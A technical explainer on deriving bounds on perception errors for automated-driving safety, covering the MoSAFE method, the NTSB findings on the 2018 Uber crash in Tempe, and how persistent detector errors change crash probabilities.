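The calculation so far covers only a single interruption. The timing proof used an automaton to cover every permitted sequence of misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead use a theorem that, for any set of separate interruptions, some single interruption of the same total length leads to an impact at least as hard. They omit the proof from the paper.

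A single interruption in braking can be as harmful as two that last longer in total, because the planner uses the time between the two to correct the car's speed. In one example, braking stops twice, for 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first interruption, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². After the second, it brakes as hard as it can but still hits a stopped car at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds has the same result.

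An earlier interruption makes the car more vulnerable to the next one. If the car already has to brake at 2 m/s², the reconstructed equations predict contact after a second interruption of only 1.49 seconds. But this requires the car to be travelling at about 4.5 m/s when the second interruption begins, which happens only if the first lasted at least 0.60 seconds. Together the two interruptions last at least 2.09 seconds, which is still longer than 1.97 seconds.

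Because of the theorem, an engineer only has to count the steps without braking. At 0.1 seconds per step, 1.97 seconds is 19.7 steps, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima round down to 19. If braking fails in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps, there is no collision. The rounding adds a small margin, because exactly 19 steps without braking last 1.9 seconds and would also be harmless in this model.

### From the brakes back to the detector

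MoSAFE converts the limit on braking interruptions into a limit on detector errors using weakest preconditions, a technique Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975 for reasoning about computer programs. The weakest precondition of an outcome is the set of all inputs that lead to it. Programmers normally use it to find the inputs for which a program works correctly, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima use it to find the errors that lead to a crash. They start at the brakes and work backwards one component at a time.

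Each time step in which the tracker fails to report the stopped car interrupts braking for one step. Nothing else can interrupt braking in this model, because the planner always receives the correct speed, and it receives the correct distance whenever the tracker reports the car. Braking can therefore be interrupted for 19 or more steps only if the tracker fails to report the car in at least 19 steps.

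In the model, the tracker keeps reporting an object for up to c consecutive frames without a detection. If the gap lasts longer, the tracker drops the object until the next detection. For c = 9, a run of 12 false negatives hides the stopped car from the planner for only 3 frames, and a run of 9 has no effect.

The exact set of detector errors that produce 19 missing frames at the tracker's output is hard to write down because it depends on how the errors are grouped. The paper therefore uses a larger but simpler set. This tracker can remove errors but never adds any, so 19 missing frames at its output require at least 19 false negatives at its input. Nineteen are enough if the detector misses the car from the first frame, because the tracker then has no track to maintain and every false negative reaches the planner.

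The backward analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can work out which camera images would make a neural network miss a car. As part of the safety case, engineers have to estimate from test data how often the detector exceeds the limit on missed detections.

The resulting window bound allows at most 18 false negatives in any 150 consecutive frames. A detector that stays within this bound cannot cause a collision through missed detections in this scenario. The bound is a requirement for the detector derived from the car's motion, whereas the bound in the timing proof came from an analysis of the processor. No analysis of the network shows that the detector meets this requirement.

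### What the simple count costs

Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in every fifth frame. Over 150 frames, it produces 30 false negatives, more than the 18 that the bound permits. But no two are consecutive, so a tracker that can bridge one missed frame fills in every miss, and the car brakes as if the detector had made no errors. The bound therefore rejects a detector that is safe under the model.

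A more precise limit could count only the errors that the tracker doesn't compensate for. With c = 9, and if the tracker is already tracking the stopped car, a run of up to 9 false negatives would count as 0, a run of 12 as 3 and a run of 27 as 18. The braking car is safe as long as the total is at most 18. If the count resets with each approach, an automaton needs only 190 states to check this rule, because it tracks 10 values for the length of the current run and 19 for the total so far.

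The more precise rule would rely much more heavily on the tracker. If a detector reports the stopped car only in every tenth frame, it makes 135 errors in 150 frames, and this rule counts none of them. That is correct in the model, where the tracker has the exact distance even during a gap. A real tracker has to estimate the distance from earlier detections, and its estimate may drift. The simple count avoids this reliance because it counts errors even when the tracker hides them.

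However, even the simple count assumes that the tracker never adds errors, and some trackers do. Many systems wait for several detections before treating an object as real, so that a single false positive does not make the car brake. For example, the timing calculations in *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) allow five frames to confirm an object. After dropping a stopped car, such a tracker would keep it hidden from the planner for several more frames, even if the detector made no further errors.

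In the worst case, such a tracker could turn harmless detector errors into a permanent failure to report a stopped car. Suppose it needs five detections in a row to confirm a car, and the detector misses every fifth frame. If the tracker has already confirmed the stopped car, it keeps reporting it through each missed frame. Otherwise, it never gets more than four detections in a row, so it never reports the car, which leads to a crash. This violates the timing proof's assumption that one hit restores correct information.

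A limit of one miss in five frames also appears in an actual requirement for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that its developers tested in simulation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) requires that in 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten frames per second, the system miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame (20 percent).

The window bound would exclude long runs of misses if it applied to every window, but the requirement allows 1 percent of windows to violate it. A run of 24 misses, which lasts 2.4 seconds, causes violations in 26 overlapping windows. The system could have one such run in every 2,600 windows, or about 4 minutes and 20 seconds of video with a pedestrian in view, and still meet the requirement. SMIRK's requirements apply once a pedestrian is less than 4 seconds from a collision, so the run would take up more than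 half of the remaining time.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) counts misses much more crudely than MoSAFE. It uses the same scenario with a tracker that loses the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and calculates that another 5 misses lead to a crash. But its safety estimate conservatively treats every missed car in the relevant part of the image as a crash, so one missed frame counts the same as 14.

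### A test on a full driving stack

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the model using WISE-ADS, a complete set of driving software that includes a LiDAR-based neural detector, a tracker, planners and controllers. They ran it in a simulator with a detailed model of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. Earlier experiments had shown that the simulated car brakes much like the real one on a test track.

They first adjusted the model's parameters to this car and software, and added the reaction delays that the simple example leaves out. The adjusted model predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe. If the tracker is already tracking the stopped car, it keeps reporting the car through 9 more missed frames, which brings the total to 16.

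They then removed the stopped car from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the moment the model had identified as the most dangerous. They ran 100 simulations for each length. The braking car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17 percent of the runs with 24, and crashed in all of them with 27.

The model's limit of 16 was conservative, mainly because the model assumes maximum acceleration throughout the interruption, while the actual software accelerated more gently. The results also show that an average error rate is a poor measure of safety, since four additional missed frames at the worst moment changed the outcome from no crashes to a crash in every run.

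In this test, the car stopped within 56 frames if there were no errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that engineers can limit the crash risk by limiting the probability of 24 or more missed detections, in a row or scattered, within 56 consecutive frames. This limit comes from the simulation. The model supports the claim that the car is safe only up to 16 misses, so from 17 to 23 the claim depends on the simulation.

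A simulation provides weaker evidence than a proof. Even if the true probability of a crash were 3 percent, 100 runs would have about a 5 percent chance of showing no crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also simulated only unbroken runs of misses, because according to the model these are more dangerous than scattered ones. So for scattered misses, the limit depends on that part of the model, including its simple tracker, being right.

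The model saved a lot of computing time because it had already determined which type of error to test and when to inject it. All 500 simulations took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search with random error sequences would have needed orders of magnitude more runs.

### Other error patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also modelled a slower vehicle that merges in front of the car, a vehicle ahead that brakes hard, and a junction where the car has to yield. In two further scenarios, the car accelerates by mistake, once while waiting behind a stopped vehicle and once while following a moving one. They found three useful forms of pattern for these cases:

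- a number of errors anywhere within a window, as in the main example
- a number of consecutive errors anywhere within a window
- a number of consecutive errors at the beginning of a scenario.

The third form has no counterpart among the weakly-hard constraints described earlier, which apply equally to every part of a sequence. It would suit situations where the first moments are decisive, such as when another vehicle suddenly appears close ahead. To check such a limit, a monitor or test needs the scenario's start time.

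Suppose the automated car always detects the stopped car but brakes 14 percent less than it should. Because the planner keeps recalculating, the car gradually corrects for the error and overshoots its intended stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even if it brakes at only half the required rate, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, which is within the 5-metre gap. The required braking depends on the square of the speed, so a speed estimate 7 percent too low reduces braking by 14 percent, and one 29 percent too low halves it.

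Missed detections and speed errors that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. If the speed estimate is too low, the car brakes less between missed detections and has less room to make up for them. The limit on missed detections must then be recalculated assuming the largest permitted speed error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the remaining cases, in which one or both limits are exceeded, as separate branches of a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of causes.

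False positives need their own limit, because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind. They can also last a long time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example in which a tracker kept tracking a false object for 19 seconds.

### Other speeds, roads and scenarios

The derivation also works with letters in place of the scenario's numbers. Let g be the standstill gap, b the planned braking rate, B the maximum braking rate and a the acceleration during an interruption. If a single interruption is still the worst case, the shortest one that causes contact lasts

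t = √( 2g(B − b) / ((a + b)(a + B)) ).

This formula is part of the reconstruction and doesn't appear in the paper. The table below changes one value of the main example at a time and rounds as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do.

| Change to the example | Shortest dangerous interruption (s) | Permitted misses | Frames in a normal stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.97 | 18 | 150 |
| starting and top speed 30 m/s instead of 15 | 1.97 | 18 | 300 |
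| planned braking 2 m/s² instead of 1 | 1.49 | 13 | 75 |
| planned braking 3 m/s² instead of 1 | 1.18 | 10 | 50 |
| maximum braking 4 m/s² instead of 8 | 1.73 | 16 | 150 |
| standstill gap 2 m instead of 5 m | 1.25 | 11 | 150 |
| no acceleration during the interruption | 2.96 | 28 | 150 |

The starting speed does not appear in the formula, because the most dangerous moment comes when the car has almost stopped. A car that starts at 30 metres per second can still tolerate only 18 misses, although its approach takes twice as many frames. The share of frames it can miss therefore falls from 12 to 6 percent, so a percentage derived at one speed would be wrong at another. The car would also have to detect the stopped car from 455 metres away to brake this gently.

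The planned braking rate and the standstill gap matter more, and the designer can choose both. Braking later and harder leaves less margin, so the detector has to be correspondingly better. In the last row, the planner holds its speed after losing an object instead of accelerating, and the car can tolerate an interruption almost a second longer. Reaction delays extend every interruption, so a delay of half a second would lower the limit in the main example from 1.97 to about 1.47 seconds.

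A car following another vehicle on a motorway may have far less time. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated the vehicle ahead disappearing from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and the following car crashed in 27.3 percent of runs. At ten frames per second, 0.4 seconds is four frames. An operational design domain that includes both motorways and slow approaches to stopped cars therefore needs either several limits or one strict enough for the most demanding scenario.

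Hsiao and colleagues apply similar physics to a wider range of scenarios, including vehicles that cut in, vehicles that change lanes and reveal an obstacle, and a curved road. They calculate how much delay the car can tolerate before it has to brake, and from that how many frames per second each camera's software must process. In their tests, the car stayed safe with 36 percent or less of the frames that a system running at 30 frames per second would process. This result does not show that a detector can safely miss the remaining frames, because their system processes frames at regular intervals, whereas a detector can miss the same object many times in a row.

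Steering is a harder case, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave it to future research. In the braking scenario, every false negative leaves the car faster and closer than planned. Errors in lane position can pull the car left in one frame and right in the next, so it is not clear that one long run of errors is the worst case. In the earlier lane example under the hold policy, the car exceeded its limit only after a second run of misses. A limit for steering errors would probably have to account for their direction and timing as well as their number.

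The method also requires a point between the driving software's components where an engineer can tell whether the stopped car is present in the data. Without one, the engineer cannot trace a crash back to the detector. Some newer designs train perception and planning together as one large neural network, whose parts exchange long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning to a human reader. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their backward analysis does not work for such systems, because nobody can specify what a correct list would be.

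## The 2018 Uber crash: an object detected but misinterpreted

The limit for the braking car covers only false negatives, so it does not cover a crash in which the software detects the other road user throughout. In one such crash, on the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier and tracked her until the impact.

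The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a timeline in steps of 0.1 seconds. The car was a Volvo XC90 with experimental driving software and an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) on a street with working street lights but no crosswalk nearby. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

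### How the software predicted paths

The software assigned each detected object to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and from the object's tracking history, which is the list of its earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally received the goal of continuing along that lane. The NTSB describes several rules that mattered in the crash:

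- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- An object of class "other" had no goal. The software assumed that it was standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

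The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each entry in the timeline applies until the next one:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from LiDAR, as are all later classes) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, changing several times | standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
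| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of the object, which it took to be stationary. The woman was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

The lost history explains only part of the failure. Between 2.5 and 1.6 seconds before impact, the class stayed the same, so the software had a history to use. It still predicted that the bicycle would follow the left lane, because it had assigned a goal that was wrong for someone walking across the road. The NTSB therefore also blames the software's failure to classify the person as a pedestrian and a design that never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

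### The delay in emergency braking

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or changing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during this second but received no alert when it began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

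After the one-second delay, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. It did this in Tempe, where the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. Deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, longer than the time that remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had started braking immediately within these limits, it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the delay and let deceleration increase by up to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

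By the same estimate, the car could have stopped in front of her if it had started braking 2.2 seconds before impact. The software's rules made the outcome change abruptly at this point. If the software had recognised the danger a few frames later, it would have classed the situation as an emergency, waited one second, and then calculated that the car could no longer stop in time. But in the scenario with the stopped car, a slightly longer error leads to a slightly harder impact.

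### The operator and the probable cause

The operator was the main safeguard against such failures. She had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. About 6 seconds before impact she looked down towards the bottom of the console, and she looked up about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it.

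According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The agency concludes that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traces all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also lists the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

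Perception errors appear in a separate finding rather than in this statement of cause. The finding was that Uber did not adequately manage the foreseeable limits of its software, including the software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

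### What an error counter would have recorded

With one frame every 0.1 seconds, the software had 56 frames between the first detection and the impact. The number of errors depends on the definition of a correct frame:

| A frame is correct if the software | Correct frames | Longest error run |
|---|---|---|
| detects the woman as an object of any class | 56 | 0 |
| classifies her as a bicycle or a pedestrian | 23 | 30 |
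| places her at least partly in the car's path | 15 | 41 |
| places her fully in the car's path | 12 | 44 |
| classifies her as a pedestrian | 0 | 56 |
| predicts that she will walk across the road | 0 | 56 |

If only missed detections count as errors, the sequence satisfies every possible window bound, including one that permits no errors. The car could detect the object every time and still be in a fatal crash because its response depended on the object's predicted path.

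A limit on unusable path predictions would have revealed the problem. If the car has to start braking 2.2 seconds before impact, it can tolerate at most about 34 of them after the first detection. In the crash there were 44 before the software placed the woman fully in the car's path. This is the third form of limit found by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a maximum number of consecutive errors at the beginning of a scenario.

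Such a limit is harder to apply than a limit on missed detections, however. A predicted path can only be checked some seconds later, and a pedestrian who suddenly turns back can make a sensible prediction wrong. Path errors also have several sources. In Tempe, the object's class came from perception, while the goals and the rule about tracking history were design decisions in the prediction software. A supplier who certifies only the detector can't promise a limit on path errors, because another vehicle's software would predict different paths from the same detections.

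A third option is to count changes of class, since each one deleted the history. The timeline shows five changes outside the period from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, and that period contains only 12 frames. The class changed in at most 17 of the 56 frames, but the software had no usable path in 44, so the effect of a change lasted beyond the frame in which it occurred.

### When one correct frame is not enough

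One of the timing proof's five assumptions is that a single hit restores correct information. Uber's software violated this assumption because, whenever it assigned the object a new class, it no longer had the earlier positions it needed to estimate movement. After the change to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, the software took 0.3 seconds to predict any movement. After the change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, it took 0.1 seconds, and both predictions were wrong.

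Under these rules, a correct classification could even have made things worse. Suppose the software had classified the woman as a bicycle for a second and then, for one frame, correctly as a pedestrian. Because the class had changed, the software would have discarded the history. It would then have had no goal for her and no measured speed from which to predict a crossing. If it had classified her as a bicycle again in the next frame, it would have discarded the history a second time.

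A sequence that alternates forever between correct and wrong frames satisfies the bound "at most 1 error in a row". This can be harmless for a control loop that recovers as soon as it gets a correct frame, but it would have left Uber's software permanently without a history of the object. A suitable limit would have to require several correct frames in a row, as one of the weakly-hard constraints described by Vreman and colleagues does. The safety proof would then need an automaton that also counts the correct frames since the last error.

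Uber instead changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes. The software also now considers that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. In a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision.

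Uber ran this simulation itself, and according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software also contained other changes. The new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the test does not show how much the retained history would have helped if her classification had kept changing.

### A vehicle that vanishes and returns

An object can also lose its history when the detector misses it for too long and the tracker drops it. This explains the motorway crashes mentioned earlier from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, which occurred in 27.3 percent of runs after the vehicle ahead had gone undetected for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the following car treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, so it braked 0.6 seconds late on average. No collisions occurred in this scenario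 without injected errors.

The mechanism is plausible. The simulated car applies its emergency brakes when the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.2 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², about the maximum in the error-free runs, it can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that keeps a constant speed if the closing speed is at most 14.4 m/s. A 0.6-second delay halves the remaining time and lowers this limit to 7.2 m/s.

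The figure of 27.3 percent is much less certain. The study inserted chosen errors into the detector's output to reproduce the effects of deliberate attacks on LiDAR. It did not measure how often or for how long a real detector loses a vehicle. It also doesn't specify the simulator, the vehicles' speeds, the tracker's settings or the number of runs with errors. "More than 0.4 seconds" could mean half a second or several seconds, and the collision rate would depend heavily on the mix of durations.

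Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the error-free runs, time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, but emergency braking, which should start only below 1.2 seconds, occurred in 6.1 percent of them. The study also reports that the car came within one metre of an obstacle in 2.3 percent of the 120 error-free runs in stop-and-go traffic, but two runs would be 1.7 percent and three would be 2.5 percent. The study supports the claim that a lost history can delay braking, but its collision rate should not be used in a safety calculation for a real car.

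The same caution applies to its tests of countermeasures. Slowing the car when perception became unstable reduced the collision rate from 27.3 to 9.4 percent and made the average journey 6.8 percent longer. Another measure allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle had been present for three consecutive frames. This cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent, but the car must also wait three frames when a real vehicle reappears after a gap. The study gives no separate collision rate for this rule, so the effect of the extra wait on collisions is unknown.

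## How long real detector errors last

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software took 44 consecutive frames to place the woman fully in the car's path. We can't tell from one crash whether such long runs are common. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulations, the braking car began to crash at 24 missed frames. Errors lasting for seconds could exceed that limit in a single run, while a detector with errors of only a frame or two would rarely reach it.

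### Long errors in recorded drives

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* reports several long errors from three detection systems run on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. nuScenes provides the true positions of nearby vehicles twice a second, and Argoverse 2 provides them ten times a second. CenterPoint and AB3DMOT use only LiDAR, while BEVFusion also uses cameras. Because the systems ran on recordings, their errors did not affect how the car drove.

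The evaluation has three steps:

1. In each annotated frame, an algorithm pairs the reported vehicles with real ones. The centres of a pair may be at most 2 metres apart.
2. A real vehicle without a partner counts as a false negative, and a reported vehicle without a partner counts as a false positive.
3. The evaluation groups all errors that concern the same object and calculates their effect on braking. For a missed vehicle, this is the hardest braking the car would need at any moment. For a false one, it is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it.

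The paper describes these cases:

| Error | System and dataset | Duration | Calculated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed vehicle ahead in the same lane | BEVFusion, Argoverse 2 | about 16 s | braking at up to 2.4 m/s² |
| missed vehicle ahead in the same lane | BEVFusion, nuScenes | 38 frames (about 19 s) | braking at 10 m/s², the highest value the method allows |
| false vehicle ahead | AB3DMOT, nuScenes | 39 frames (about 19 s) | 7.2 m/s of lost speed |
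| false vehicle | BEVFusion, nuScenes | 24 frames (12 s) | 17.5 m/s of lost speed |

At ten frames per second, 16 seconds is about 160 frames, more than six times the limit of 24. The two errors of about 19 seconds may have lasted longer, because nuScenes recordings are only 20 seconds long.

The paper points out that under the 2-metre rule, a vehicle reported 2.1 metres from its true position counts as a miss, although a real planner could cope with the difference. The 16-second miss may therefore have been a detection in slightly the wrong place, which is much less dangerous than no detection.

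These cases show that errors can last many seconds, but not how often they do. The score for a missed vehicle depends only on the worst moment, so a vehicle missed in one frame can get the same score as one missed for 16 seconds.

The score for a false vehicle grows with its duration. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer false cars than CenterPoint (36,239 compared with 40,172), but they would have made the automated car lose about 50 percent more speed in total. The paper says this is because AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had the higher total speed loss, and the average false car caused far less speed loss with either system. The paper attributes this partly to the many short-lived false objects that appear with ten annotations per second. nuScenes has only two per second, so an error of 0.3 seconds can fall between two annotated frames, and the dataset probably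 overstates the share of long errors.

### Errors that last a single frame

A detector can also lose an object for one frame and find it again in the next. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines such an error as a sharp drop in the detector's confidence score between frames where the score is high. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) observes that neural detectors often lose objects from one frame to the next even when little has moved. Detectors also often find an object in only one image of a stereo pair, although the two cameras have almost the same view at the same moment.

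In *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018), a widely used detector called YOLO processed one image per second from three fixed street cameras. Two cars were in a New York alley for about 20 seconds, but YOLO sometimes reported only one. At a café, it reported zero, one or two people while only one was there. This detector is old, but Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues still list unstable detection across video frames as a safety concern in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024).

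A tracker can fill a one-frame gap in detections, but only once the detector has found the object. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car that the detector finds only ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway, when a collision may already have happened.

The same network can plausibly produce both kinds of error. A detector reports an object if its confidence score is above a threshold. If the score is close to the threshold, tiny changes in the image can push it above or below, and the detection flickers. If the score is far below, the detector misses the object in every frame until something in the scene changes.

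### Why errors persist

At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between frames. A stopped car 50 metres ahead looks about 3 percent larger in the next image and otherwise almost the same. The network performs the same calculation on both images, so it will often make the same error twice. Motro and Ghosh argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which makes errors in nearby frames highly correlated.

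Several conditions can keep an error going:

- Occlusion: a lorry hides part of a smaller vehicle until one of them moves.
- Weather and light: fog or a low sun can impair detection for minutes or hours.
- Distance and material: in an example from Motro and Ghosh, a LiDAR-based detector lost a distant car for three frames, probably in part because black surfaces absorb laser light.
- Gaps in the training data: Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.
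- Misleading surroundings: in another example from Motro and Ghosh, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle. The false detection disappeared a few frames later, when the viewing angle changed.

An attacker can also cause a run of errors, for example with a patch designed to make a network miss a stop sign, as Abrecht and colleagues describe.

Some errors end as the car approaches an object, because the object appears larger and the viewing angle changes. But if a car follows another at a constant distance or waits behind it at a traffic light, the image barely changes, so the error may continue. In the 16-second case, both vehicles slowed down and stopped while the error lasted. A waiting car that fails to detect the vehicle in front may start to accelerate, a scenario that Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled.

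### The same error rate with and without memory

Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 5 percent of frames. If the frames are independent, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next any more likely. The probability that the detector misses the car in all of 24 given frames is then

0.05²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³².

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) similarly calculate that a 99 percent accurate detector processing 20 images per second has a 10⁻⁴⁰ probability of missing an obstacle for a full second. They use this figure to show that ordinary random simulation would practically never find a crash caused by such a miss.

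Now suppose that errors persist. After a miss, the detector misses the car again with probability 0.95, but its overall miss rate is still 5 percent. The first of the 24 frames is a miss with probability 0.05, and each of the remaining 23 is a miss with probability 0.95:

0.05 × 0.95²³ ≈ 0.015.

The probability is now about 1.5 percent. On average, this detector finds the car in 380 consecutive frames, then misses it in the next 20. At ten frames per second, a run of 24 or more misses occurs about once every 2 minutes and 10 seconds of video with the car in view. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the average wait for such a run would be more than 10²² years.

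The table shows how the result depends on persistence. The overall miss rate is 5 percent in every row.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Average length of an error run (frames) | Probability of missing all 24 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent frames) | 1.05 | 6 × 10⁻³² |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.0% |

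Average accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging whether a detector satisfies a window bound, and it can even rank two detectors in the wrong order. A detector that misses 20 percent of frames independently has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of missing all 24 frames in a window. A detector that misses only 1 percent of frames, but with a persistence of 0.95, has a 0.3 percent probability of missing all 24.

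The value of 0.95 in this example is an assumption, not a measurement. It corresponds to an average error run of 2 seconds, much shorter than the longest errors in the recorded drives but much longer than a flicker.

### Perception error models

To test a planner in simulation, an engineer can replace the sensors and detector with a perception error model, which takes the true objects in the scene and returns them with realistic errors. Some of these models have no memory, so the errors they produce at one time step don't depend on earlier errors.

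Innes and Ramamoorthy trained such a model on a YOLO detector's results for the KITTI dataset, a collection of traffic images. It predicts the probability of detection from an object's type, position, orientation and degree of occlusion. The simulation then determines separately for each frame whether the object is detected. In their scenario, a car follows another at 70 kilometres per hour until the car in front brakes abruptly. They estimated the probability of a crash at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

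This estimate is valid only if the model's inputs include everything that makes errors persist. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that time of day, weather and road reflections also affect detection. If fog makes detection harder in every frame of an approach, the misses are no longer independent, and the true crash probability could be many orders of magnitude higher.

#### Models with memory

A simple model with memory is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The detector with a persistence of 0.95 is an example. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) controls the chain with two settings: the long-run share of time in each state, and the average time before the state changes, which can be up to 10 seconds. An engineer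 can therefore keep the error rate constant and vary only how long the errors last.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a chain of this kind to real sensor data in *PEM*. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on nuScenes recordings and counted how often a miss followed another miss and how often one followed a detection. The model has separate probabilities for each zone around the car (30-degree sectors divided into 10-metre rings) and for each of four levels of visibility. Where data is scarce, it relies more on the values of neighbouring zones.

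They then simulated each combination of three traffic scenarios and three sensor sets 500 times. The car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs with only a camera, and in none with LiDAR. The camera-only system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but failed because it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the detection rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

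The probabilities in such a model depend on the time between annotated frames, which is half a second in nuScenes. A detector with a persistence of 0.95 at ten frames per second has a persistence of about 0.77 over half a second. An engineer who used 0.77 for each 0.1-second frame would underestimate the probability of 24 misses in a row by a factor of more than 100.

#### The distribution of run lengths

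*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) measured the lengths of error runs directly, though only in a simulator. The researchers manually drove a car through a virtual San Francisco for 10 minutes while a version of YOLO used in Apollo processed the camera images. The number of consecutive frames in which it missed a vehicle or pedestrian followed an exponential distribution, which means that the share of runs exceeding a given length falls by a constant factor with each additional frame.

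Independent frames and a two-state Markov chain both produce a distribution of this shape. They differ in how quickly it falls, so the shape alone does not show whether errors persist. Long runs are rare, but the distribution has no maximum run length, so an engineer cannot derive a bound on consecutive errors from it.

Ten minutes of driving is also too short to show how long the longest runs last. Suppose a detector never recognises 1 percent of vehicles because of their unusual shape, and misses each of the others in 4 percent of frames, independently. The overall miss rate is again about 5 percent. An engineer who fits a single two-state chain to this detector would find that only 23 percent of misses are followed by another miss, and would calculate a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ for 24 misses in a row. The true probability is 1 percent, because the detector misses the unusual vehicles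 in every frame. Fitting separate chains for different distances and levels of visibility would not help, because the long runs are caused by the vehicles' shape.

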